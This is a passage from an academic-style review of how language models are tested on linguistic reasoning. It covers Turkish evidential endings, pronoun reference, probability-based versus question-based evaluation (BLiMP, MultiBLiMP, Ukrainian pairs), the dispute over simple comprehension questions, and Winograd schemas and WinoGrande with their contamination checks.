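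*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tested whether the choice of ending also depends on how far people trust a source. Seventy-five Turkish speakers completed sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water..." and "According to the lady next door, the water...". The information is secondhand in both cases, so any difference in endings should come from trust in the source. Among completions with one of the two endings, -DI made up 67.7% after trusted sources and 51.8% after less trusted ones.

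Ten models completed 200 similar sentences under three different prompts. None was among the leading models of the time, and several were small models adapted to Turkish. With an open prompt, Gemma 3 27B used -DI 9.6 points more often after trusted sources, but Orbita used it 14 points less often. Many completions contained neither ending. When the models had to choose between two given words, most chose -DI slightly more often after trusted sources, but no model's difference was statistically reliable after correcting for testing several models.

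In Karakaş and Şimşek's study, one model matched the size of the human effect, but only with one prompt. This is a narrower result than the clear gap they see between people and models. They note that the models' accuracy stayed near chance, if -DI counts as correct after trusted sources and -mIş after the others. By that standard, people's completions would be only 58% correct, the same as the best model's. That model, a Turkish version of Gemma 2, also matched people's 16-point difference between the two kinds of source. Its difference was only 7 points with the open prompt and 2 points when the prompt asked for the past tense. People completed sentences in only one format, so we don't know how much their answers would vary with the format either.

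### When can "he" refer back to "someone"?

"Someone was singing" follows from "Her brother was singing". It also introduces a person whom later sentences can describe, so a speaker can continue with "He had a deep voice". That continuation is odd after "I hope someone was singing", because there may have been no singer, and after "Everyone was singing", which doesn't single out any one person.

If S(*x*) again stands for "*x* was singing" and D(*x*) for "*x* had a deep voice", then "Someone was singing. He had a deep voice" amounts to ∃*x* (S(*x*) ∧ D(*x*)), where the same person was singing and had a deep voice. But "No one was singing" gives "he" no singer to refer to. Words such as "not", "every" and "if" usually stop a later pronoun from referring back in this way.

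Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, tested this in six models, four from the Llama 3 family and two older ones from OpenAI. They measured the probability the models assigned to different texts, rather than asking them questions. For example, "He dreamed of the harvest" should fit better after "A farmer worked in the field" than after "Every farmer worked in the field". People chose the more acceptable of two texts, and 85 of the 104 participants passed the attention check. The Llama models got about 75% of such comparisons right, while people made almost no errors.

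The models had more trouble with double negation. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" means that he did own one, so the text can continue "It was away on the meadow", which it can't do after "The farmer didn't own a cow". People usually saw this difference, but two of the models reversed it more often than not.

Adding "in fact" to the start of the continuation helped most models with the double negatives. But it also made all six models favour the continuation after "The farmer didn't own a cow" over the one after "The farmer owned a cow". People's choices hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to a familiar combination of words, because "in fact" often occurs near double negatives. "Either" had a similar influence. Models correctly preferred "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" to the version with "and",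 but they performed at about chance without "either".

People and models differed on sentences with "if". Under the standard rule, "He also feeds it" should fit better after "John owns a donkey, and he beats it" than after "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", because the "if" sentence doesn't establish that a donkey exists. The models followed this rule, but people preferred "He also feeds it" after the "if" sentence. People may have understood it as part of the same imagined situation, in which John does own a donkey.

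An indefinite phrase also normally introduces somebody or something new. If John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too, there are two dogs, so "The dog is very cute" is an odd continuation. *LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) tested seven models on such texts and compared the results with ratings from about 80 people. Nearly all the models were sensitive to the fact that "the dog" needs a dog to refer to, and that "the dogs" needs more than one. But only Llama 3 70B did better than chance at preferring "The dog is very cute" after a text in which only John owns a dog to the same sentence after a text in which both men do. People were right on 75% of these comparisons.

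The models did better when the text said that Mark owned "a different dog". Zhu and Frank conclude that the models could interpret "the dog" but did not reliably treat the second "a dog" as a new dog. Each comparison used only 16 items, so small differences between models mean little.

### Which differences remain?

Among these tests, the conditionals provide the best evidence that people and recent large models still differ, because people and 2025 models, including GPT-5, answered the same questions. The presupposition ratings also suggest that GPT-5 differs from people, though less clearly. Newer models still had trouble with users' false beliefs, which is an error by any standard, since someone who says "I believe that X" is claiming to believe X.

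The differences over pronouns and indefinites may be out of date. Both studies used older or smaller models because they needed the probability a model gives to each word of a text, which OpenAI did not provide for its newer models. The failures with Theo's wife and the Turkish endings also come mostly from small models.

On several of these tests, a model that follows the standard theory will answer less like people do. People usually conclude that Paul didn't get his €50 and that Theo has a wife, but neither conclusion follows under that theory. The plain "I hope" items from 2023 avoid this problem because the answer is neutral both for people and under the theory. The pizza sentence would make a poor trivial item by either standard, since 43% of people's answers differed from the one the researchers expected.

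## Does asking a model measure what it knows?

Researchers test language models in two main ways. They can ask a model a question and read its answer, as Basmov and colleagues did with the choices "true, false or neutral". Or they can compare the probabilities the model gives to two pieces of text, without asking it anything. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other, so a wrong answer alone does not show that the model has failed to learn what the question tests.

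Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the difference with the words "The keys to the cabinet". To test whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can give it these words and check whether "are" is a more probable next word than "is". The researcher can instead quote the words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The correct answer is "are" in both tests, but the second also requires the model to understand the question.

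### Comparing two sentences

For any piece of text, a language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(w₁w₂…wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The table does this for a correct sentence and an incorrect one, with invented figures.

| Next word | "The cats annoy Tim" | "The cats annoys Tim" |
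|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cats | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |
| Tim | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| Whole sentence | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

Both sentences are very improbable, as almost any particular sentence is, but the correct one is about 27 times as probable as the other, so the model gets this pair right. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Here the sums are −26.2 and −29.5, a difference of 3.3.

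The comparison is fair only if the sentences are otherwise alike. An extra word nearly always lowers the total, and so does a rare word. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, a grammar test for Romanian, correct for both with a score called SLOR:

SLOR = [log P(sentence) − log P_u(sentence)] / *n*

P_u is the probability the sentence would have if each word's probability depended only on how common the word is, and *n* is the number of words or word pieces. If "annoy" is twice as common as "annoys", that difference in frequency accounts for 0.7 of the 3.3 in the example. Dividing the remaining 2.6 by the four words leaves the correct sentence ahead by about 0.65.

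### BLiMP

The standard grammar test of this kind is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or *BLiMP*. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built it by writing templates for 67 types of minimal pair and having a program fill each template with words from a list of more than 3,000, making 1,000 pairs per type. The pair about the cats and Tim comes from this test. Other pairs test where words can go ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?") or which verbs take an object ("Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" against "Rose wasn't boasting Mark").

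Twenty people checked the labels by choosing the better sentence in each of five pairs of every type. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs, while individual choices agreed with it 88.6% of the time. The best model tested, GPT-2, scored 81.5%, 7 points behind the average person and 15 behind the majority. That result is now out of date. Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, scored 99.2% on English agreement pairs from MultiBLiMP, a later collection, before its makers trained it to follow instructions.

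A grammar test can cover things that a trivial inference test leaves out, such as agreement and word order. Researchers can also use it on a model that has learned only to predict text and cannot reliably answer questions, so it is well suited to finding out what models learn from text on their own, which is what Basmov and colleagues wanted to know.

But BLiMP does not test whether one sentence follows from another. "Her brother was singing", "Someone was singing" and "I hope that her brother was singing" are all good English, and a model could prefer each of them to any ungrammatical variant without recognizing that the first implies the second. BLiMP comes closest to testing inference with words like "ever", which fits in "The truck hasn't ever tipped over" but not in "The truck has ever tipped over". Such words mostly occur where replacing a general word with a more specific one keeps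 a true sentence true. A model needs some sensitivity to negation to place them, but it could still get the inferences wrong.

### What does a question add?

Hu and Levy argue that asking a model a question tests both whether it has learned a rule and whether it can report what the rule implies for a quoted sentence. The second requirement is a task demand. People who speak the language can usually meet it, but researchers cannot assume that a model can.

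They compared the two methods on six models, including text-davinci-003, which Basmov and colleagues also tested. In one task, the models had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". In others, they had to prefer a grammatical sentence from BLiMP or a similar collection to an ungrammatical one. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave scores at least as high as asking questions did. Models that scored above chance did better when the question showed both sentences than when it asked about one at a time. The less a question resembled predicting the next word, the less closely the answers matched the probabilities.

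Hu and Levy conclude that failing a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They tried only three kinds of question, gave no solved examples and tested no chat models, whose probabilities OpenAI did not provide. Their results show that questioning a model and measuring its probabilities can give different answers, but not how much the two methods differ for the chatbots that people use.

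### Do answers match probabilities in newer models?

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared measuring probabilities with asking the model, using 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. They used 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 378 from a linguistics journal, with eight different questions. Both methods gave high accuracy. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when measured by probability, while larger ones were more accurate when asked.

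Yet the two methods often failed on different pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Suppose each method is right on 90% of pairs. Both would be wrong on 1% of pairs if their errors were unrelated, and on 10% if their errors always coincided. An agreement of 0.25 corresponds to about 3%, so each method would be right on about two thirds of the pairs that the other gets wrong.

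Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities. If so, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The researchers found no such advantage. The answers reflected some knowledge of grammar, but not privileged access to the probabilities the model uses to produce text.

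*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) gives more direct evidence that chat models know some grammar they do not express when asked. Chen and Jumelet credit this finding to Song and colleagues, although the larger models in Song and colleagues' study did better when asked. Chen and Jumelet used MultiBLiMP, whose 121,305 pairs test agreement in 101 languages. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest chat model they tested from each of six families. Guessing would give 50%.

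| Chat model | By probability | When asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 |

Llama did fairly well when tested by the probabilities it assigned, but only slightly better than chance when asked. A researcher who had only its answers would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about agreement. In the languages with the most text online, the gap between the two measures shrank from 23 points in the smallest version of Gemma 3 to 4 points in the largest, so this problem mainly affects tests of small models.

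Gemma 4 is the exception because chat training lowered its probability score much more than its score when asked, though both fell. Before that training, it scored 85.6% by probability and 84.4% when asked. Part of the fall in the probability score may come from the test itself. Chen and Jumelet scored the chat models on sentences placed inside the format of a conversation, where a sentence without context is unusual. Adding a line such as "The following is a sentence in German" raised Gemma 4's probability score from 76.1% to 79.8%. Probabilities therefore also depend on the wording around a sentence, though less than answers do.

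### The Ukrainian comparison

In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (November 2026) compared the methods on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences and 19 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They labelled the sentences in each pair A and B, asked the model which one was standard Ukrainian, and then asked again with the sentences swapped. A model that chooses a sentence for its content should answer with the other letter the second time.

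Ten of the models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs, because they usually chose the same letter regardless of which sentence it stood for. Only four models, all trained to follow instructions, passed the 60% consistency threshold set in advance. Three of these showed no statistically reliable difference in accuracy between the two methods. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, was somewhat more accurate when measured by probability than when asked (77% against 73%).

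The basic version of Gemma 3 12B gave consistent choices on only 19% of pairs, yet scored 84.6% on the questions. Babarytskyi and colleagues regard this score as a by-product of the model's preference for a letter, but the score averages the results for the two orders, which cancels that preference. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 units of log probability and the standard sentence by 0.5. When the standard sentence is A, the model favours it by 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and when it is B, by −3 + 0.5 = −2.5. The model answers A both times, but the average is 0.5, which counts as correct. A preference for a letter alone would give a score of about 50%, so Gemma's 84.6% suggests that it could distinguish the sentences, even though its choices were rarely consistent.

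The same study shows how probabilities can mislead. Standard Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone by name, so that Oleh becomes "Olezhe". The models gave this form the higher probability in only 15% of pairs, although they scored 95% on subject-verb agreement. Correcting for the number of word pieces raised the score on names to 32% and lowered the score on agreement to 89%. Models also did badly on a few phrases based on Russian that many Ukrainians use. For "raise an issue", the handbooks recommend "porushyty pytannia", but "pidniaty pytannia" is common in journalism, and models without extra Ukrainian training gave the recommended phrase the higher probability only 16% of the time.

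Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute these errors to how often each phrase occurs in the training text. If they are right, a low score does not show that a model is ignorant of the standard. A model that knew both what the handbooks recommend and what people write should still predict what people write. A question can specify which of the two the researcher wants. One model adapted to Ukrainian, Lapa, chose the standard sentence in 98.6% of pairs when asked, but in only 88.6% when scored by probability. Its consistency was just below the cut-off, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

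Familiar wording can also make a model look better than it is. The model may prefer "The cats annoy Tim" because it has often seen "cats" followed by similar verbs, even if it hasn't learned a rule that works for unfamiliar nouns. Choosing words at random, as BLiMP does, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### The dispute over simple questions

The disagreement about methods began with grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models whether sentences were grammatical and found that the answers were barely better than chance and often changed when the question was repeated. Jennifer Hu and others re-evaluated the models and concluded that they largely agreed with people about grammar. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the re-evaluation held people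 and models to different standards. Their objection has some force, since people are graded only on their answers.

Dentella, Günther and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023; final version November 2024). They stopped asking for judgements about grammar. Instead, they gave seven models short statements and asked ordinary questions about them, reasoning that chatbots are meant to answer questions. One item states that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy; the correct answer is yes.

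There were 40 such questions, all with common verbs and no negation. Each model answered every question three times freely and three times when told to use one word. Four hundred English speakers each answered half of the questions, also three times. People were right about 90% of the time and rarely changed their answers. The models as a group did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best, at 83% correct over both kinds of answer, followed by Llama 2 and Falcon at 66%.

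Some of the errors are hard to excuse. Told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Gemini replied that it could not tell whether anyone had read to Franck, partly because it did not know what John was reading. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models "lack a real understanding of language" and suggested that they have no mechanism for combining word meanings according to grammar.

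In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) reran the test with 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and question together, as in the original study, while the others saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. The final version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds results for GPT-5. The table gives accuracy on one-word answers.

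| Who answered | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People, original study | 90 |
| People, rerun, able to reread | 85 |
| People, rerun, unable to reread | 73 |
| Falcon 180B | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 81 |
| o1-mini | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 |

Rakshit and colleagues consider the test more natural when people cannot reread the statement, since listeners cannot replay a sentence and readers go back mainly when they have failed to understand. On that version, GPT-4 and Falcon did better than people. But the items contain up to five names, and someone who forgets whether Alice or Mary did the kissing may still have understood the statement. Hiding the statement makes people rely on memory, which the models do not have to do. The version with rereading is therefore fairer, and on it people did slightly better than GPT-4. With only 40 questions, GPT-4's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference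 could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear why the new participants did worse than the original ones even when they could reread. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that the original figure included two easy attention checks, such as asking whether a red door is red, but Dentella and colleagues write that they left these checks out. The checks were 5% of the trials, so including them would raise 85.2% to at most 85.9%. The repeated questions may have helped the original participants, or the two groups may have differed.

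### Which answers were wrong?

Rakshit and colleagues also objected to how Dentella and colleagues had marked the models' free answers. For example, when told that Molly had laughed at Andrew, Falcon correctly answered that someone had laughed at Andrew, but Dentella and colleagues had marked the answer wrong.

In the 2025 version of the rerun, two of the researchers re-marked the answers and found that a quarter had received a mark that was wrong or too harsh. Some of their own judgements were generous. For example, they defended Mixtral's answer that someone had kissed Mary, which was based on the reasoning that Mary had kissed Alice and so "engaged in kissing activity". For the 2026 version, the researchers instead had members of the public judge all 840 free answers, and changed a mark only if at least 80% of an answer's judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 marks from wrong to right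 and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain of 16 percentage points for the models.

The original marking was evidently unreliable, and the new marking was also unreliable to some extent. The judges did not reach 80% agreement either way on about 38% of the answers, so those answers cannot support a firm conclusion for or against the models.

Many of the disputed marks probably come from the questions. In one item, the text is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. Dentella and colleagues count "no" as correct, but the text doesn't rule out that someone did. In a trivial inference test with this text as the premise, the hypothesis "Molly was kissed" would be neutral. Half of the 40 questions have the answer "no", and in the published examples this means only that the text doesn't mention the event. When asked a similar question, Mistral's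 model replied that the text did not give enough information. The original team marked this reply wrong, although it was right by the strict definition of entailment.

Verbs like "kiss", "hug" and "greet" make the problem worse, because people usually do these things to each other. Such verbs appear in 40% of the items. People made more errors on these items in all three sets of human data. Bard and Gemini, two of the weakest models, also made more errors on them.

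In defence of the original study, most people took "no" to be the expected answer, and working out what a questioner wants is part of understanding a question. But it is a different skill from working out who deceived whom, so a model that gets the deceiving question right and the kissing question "wrong" may still be able to combine the meanings of words.

The first group does not appear to have published a reply to the rerun. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, a later study of grammar judgements, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) accept that size matters but maintain that larger models still do not understand language as well as people do. They tested Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, so their study does not address the perfect scores of o1-mini and GPT-5. Those scores are the strongest evidence against the original conclusion, because they do not depend on changing the marking scheme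 or giving people a harder test. The first study found real weaknesses in several models of 2023, but its questions no longer distinguish people from the best models.

The rerun also compared the probabilities that Llama 2 70B gave to "yes" and "no". The expected answer was more probable on all 40 items, although only 66% of the model's answers in the original study had been right. This comparison differs from BLiMP's because "yes" and "no" make sense only as answers to a question. It still tests whether the model can answer, though the model no longer has to put the answer into words. It also excludes "the text doesn't say" as an answer.

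The wording of a question can change which answer even a strong model treats as correct. Dentella and colleagues opened their paper with sentences that models misjudged, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which they count as ungrammatical because it compares a number of people with a single person. Goldberg and colleagues asked people to rate seven of these sentences from 1 to 7, and the Russia sentence averaged 4.85. The average ratings conflicted with the official answers on six of the seven, or on five if we divide the scale at its true midpoint, 4. GPT-4o's ratings of similar sentences resembled people's, but when the researchers told it to judge as an expert in formal syntax, it gave the official answer on five of seven.

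### Asking for "true", "false" or "neutral"

The prompt in the 2023 test of trivial inferences combines several of these demands. The model has to interpret the three labels correctly, apply the strict standard of proof, and choose a label without favoring one by default. Llama 3.1's results on agreement show that a model can have learned a rule and still do little better than chance when a question requires it to compare two quoted sentences. So a 2023 model that failed to answer "true" on 91% of the plain pronoun pairs might still have learned that if someone's brother is singing, then someone is singing.

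Ordinary questions would remove some of the demands. After "Her brother was singing", a researcher could ask "Was anyone singing?", and the model would need no special labels. But after "I hope that her brother was singing", the right answer is "can't tell", and the dispute over "no" shows how easily a yes-or-no question goes wrong in such cases. The researcher would have to offer "can't tell" as an answer, which would bring back part of the original difficulty.

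Comparing the probabilities of sentences, instead of asking the model a question, is harder for inference than for grammar. A model might find "Her brother was singing, so someone was singing" more probable than the same sentence ending in "no one was singing". This would suggest that it tells apart what follows from the premise and what contradicts it, although it might only be avoiding an unlikely combination of words. A neutral hypothesis, which the premise neither entails nor contradicts, has no obvious counterpart to compare it with. Merrill and colleagues found that even their comparison of four probabilities separates entailments from other pairs only imperfectly.

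A more practical approach is to keep the question but measure how strongly the model leans towards each label. Let

L = log P("true") − log P("neutral")

and suppose that L is 5 after "We are happy that" and 3 after "I hope". The model then answers "true" in both cases, which is wrong in the second. But the fall from 5 to 3 shows that it responds to the difference between the two phrases. A constant preference for "true" raises both values equally, so it cancels out, as the preference for a letter did in the Ukrainian test. Doan and colleagues measured changes of this kind when they added and removed "did not". The same measurement on the pronoun pairs could show whether a model that nearly always answers "true", as one version of GPT-4 did, has missed the meaning of "I hope" or has registered it too weakly to change its answer.

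Users see only a model's answer. If a chatbot summarises "I hope the payment has arrived" as saying that the payment has arrived, the reader gets the wrong information, whatever probability the model gave to the correct reading. Scores based on answers are therefore the right measure of how a system will perform for its users, but only if the test question resembles what users ask, and few users ask for "true, false or neutral".

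## How do Winograd schemas compare?

A Winograd schema is a pair of almost identical sentences in which the same pronoun refers to different things. The original example comes from computer scientist Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", most readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. When "feared" is replaced with "advocated", most readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators.

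Grammar allows both readings of both sentences. Readers choose between them using what they know about how councils and demonstrators tend to behave. A council might refuse a permit because it fears violence, or because the demonstrators advocate violence. Inferring "Someone was singing" from "Her brother was singing" requires no such knowledge.

In 2010 Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed using such pairs to test whether a program has common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reviews what became of the idea. Two of the five coauthors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the test with Levesque, and a third, Vid Kocijan, had built one of the systems that did well on it.

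### The design rules

Levesque wanted the items to be easy for people, ideally so easy that a reader would not notice the ambiguity. The twins may differ only in a word or two, and this difference has to change what the pronoun refers to. Simple associations between words must not give the answer away, which rules out pairs like these:

- The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic].
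- The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow].

Pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so the adjective alone shows what "they" refers to. A program could solve the racecar sentence by counting how often words appear together, because "racecar" and "fast" often do in ordinary text.

The best-known schema that follows the rules is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", whose twin ends in "small". The tester picks one of the twins at random and asks, for example, "What is too large?", with the trophy and the suitcase as the options. A program that ignores the changed word, perhaps by always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, will get one twin right and the other wrong, so it has an even chance on each item. In contrast, a program that always answers "true" will get all of the plain pronoun items of Basmov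 and colleagues right.

Levesque argued that schemas would also be a more robust test than textual entailment. Kocijan and colleagues add that people work out what pronouns refer to whenever they read, but do not normally sort pairs of sentences into entailment, neutral and contradiction. Schema questions thus have lighter task demands, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from confusion about the labels.

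However, good schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at a rate of about three an hour, and many promising ideas failed. One was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]." Davis dropped it because "foolish" is associated much more often with "mistake" than with "book". The standard collection, WSC273, has only 273 sentences.

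### From chance to 90%

In the only Winograd schema competition, held in 2016, six programs answered questions about 60 ambiguous pronouns from published texts, and the best got 58% right. Each question had two options, so random guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and 58% is not clearly better than that. Most of the other teams had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones.

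Over the next few years, scores on WSC273 rose quickly.

| Year | System | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program that searches for relevant knowledge | 57.1 |
| 2018 | Early language model built for the task | 63.7 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7 |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 72.5 |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3 |

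In an earlier study, people answered 143 of the schemas with 92.1% accuracy. GPT-3 came close without any special training on schemas, but Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to Square One* that its training text included some of the questions.

Researchers also turned schemas into NLI items, in a version called WNLI. The premise might be the sentence about the councilmen who feared violence, and the hypothesis the false statement "The demonstrators feared violence". In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on WNLI than a program that always gives the most common answer. In 2019, Kocijan and others turned the items back into pronoun questions, and their version of BERT scored 74.7%. They had also given it extra training, so the format may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that a model can have an ability but fail to show it when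 the question is about two sentences.

WNLI's labels also depend on the looser definition of entailment. The conclusion that the councilmen feared violence follows only if "they" means the councilmen, which is the more likely reading but not the only possible one. If entailment required certainty, a reader could defend the answer "neutral".

### The verdict on common sense

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge had achieved two of its three aims. It was easy for people and easy to mark, but it did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. People seem to use common sense to resolve these pronouns, and the test's creators had assumed that a program would have to do the same, which Kocijan and colleagues call a mistake.

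Some researchers had expected this outcome. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would encourage engineers to find "clever tricks" for one narrow problem without making progress on understanding.

The review gives two kinds of evidence for its verdict. At the time, models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for the choice. The schemas also covered only a small part of common sense; for instance, only one dealt with what people know about each other's beliefs.

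This evidence supports the claim that a high score does not establish common sense in any model. Kocijan and colleagues also held that the language models of 2022 and early 2023 could not reason with common sense consistently. Scores on schemas cannot settle whether this is true of later models.

### WinoGrande

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi et al., 2019) is a collection of about 44,000 items modelled on Winograd schemas, but with a blank instead of a pronoun. In one item, a door was louder than a window because the _ "had less grease on its hinges", and the test taker has to choose between "door" and "window". Online workers wrote the sentences in pairs, starting from random topics to avoid repetition, and other workers checked them.

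The researchers then filtered the collection to remove items that word associations could solve. They used RoBERTa to convert each item into a list of numbers representing its wording, then trained many simple classifiers to predict the answers from these numbers, each on a different random part of the data. An item became a candidate for removal if more than 75% of the classifiers got it right, because the wording probably reveals any answer that such simple classifiers can find. The researchers repeated this process on the remaining items. The filtered set has 12,282 items.

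But the filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining items have no twin, so they lack the original design's main protection against shortcuts. The filter also left some associations in place. In one item, a doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who "had terrible nerves recently". In another, the tables are round and the tablecloths are square, and the question is which of them were square.

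People answered 94% of the items correctly. RoBERTa scored 79.1% in 2019, and by 2021 a larger fine-tuned system had reached about 91%.

### Scoring twins together

A stricter way to score schemas is to give a point only if the model gets both twins right. Elazar and colleagues used this rule on a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande. A model that guesses at random gets both right 25% of the time, and one that ignores the changed word never does.

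| Test | Sentences right (%) | Pairs with both right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| WinoGrande, development set | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 |

The WSC273 percentages correspond to correct answers on 244 of 272 sentences and 108 of 136 pairs. The 108 successful pairs account for 216 of the correct answers, so the other 28 pairs share the remaining 28, exactly one each. RoBERTa therefore chose the same noun for both sentences in every pair it failed, even though the changed word should have changed its answer.

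Elazar and colleagues also looked for clues that give away the answer. They cut sentences down to the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", and kept the trophy and the suitcase as options. Nobody could work out the answer from that part alone, but RoBERTa chose the official answer 64.9% of the time on WSC273, against 53.1% on WinoGrande. So the expert-written schemas in WSC273 contained more giveaways than the filtered items in WinoGrande.

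These clues explain only part of RoBERTa's success, since it did far better on the full sentences. An earlier study had identified 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable by word association, but leaving them out hardly changed RoBERTa's score, which was still 89.5%.

To find out what models had learned before fine-tuning, Elazar and colleagues replaced "it" with "the trophy", hid the word "large", and tested whether a model gave a higher probability to "large" or "small" in its place. BERT, RoBERTa and a related model did no better than chance when they had to get both twin sentences right. Elazar and colleagues infer that much of the success on schemas came from fine-tuning. The 2022 review notes that their analysis does not cover later models that did well without fine-tuning.

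### Do paraphrases expose memorised answers?

A model that understands a schema should still solve it when it is reworded. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote the items in WinoGrande's development set so that the blank came at the end. For example, the door item could end with "there was less grease on the hinges of the _". They did the same with 100 of the original schemas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

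| Model | WinoGrande | WinoGrande, paraphrased | Original schemas | Original schemas, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66 | 56 | 76 | 51 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 52 | 79 | 49 |

Contamination, which means that the models had memorised test items from their training text, does not explain the drop on WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues checked this with Pythia and Llama 1, whose training text is public. Pythia's score fell by 11 points even though its training text contained none of the WinoGrande items. Llama 1's training text contained 22 of the 1,267 items, but the Llama 1 models did not do reliably better on these than on the rest.

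Exposure during training may explain part of the larger drop on the original schemas, which people have posted and cited online for years. One public training collection contains 58.2% of them. With only 100 items, each score has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, but the drops of 22 to 30 points are too large to be chance.

The researchers also scored the paraphrases differently. For an original item, they filled the blank with each option and compared the probabilities the model gave the words that followed, such as "had less grease on its hinges". In a paraphrase nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of "door" and "window" themselves. Gevers and colleagues consider the second method a better measure of the ability, but acknowledge that the change in scoring could explain the drop.

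Under the new measure, a model may give "door" a higher probability only because it is a more common word. Correcting for word frequency and length, as some grammar tests do, would reduce this problem. Without these corrections, or the same scoring for both versions, the lower scores don't show that the models failed to understand the paraphrases.

### Where do current models stand?

The most recent published WinoGrande scores appear to be for models from 2024 and 2025. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on the 1,767 English test items and on a new human translation of them into Estonian. These are some of the results, in per cent.

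| Model | English | Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 83.5 | 82.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, who scored 94% on the English items in 2019. GPT-5 might have done better with its reasoning turned on.

The Estonian scores are another check on contamination. The five commercial models averaged 87.8% on the Estonian translation, which was so new that they are very unlikely to have memorised it, and 88.2% on the English version. Memorisation of the English sentences therefore probably explains little of their success.

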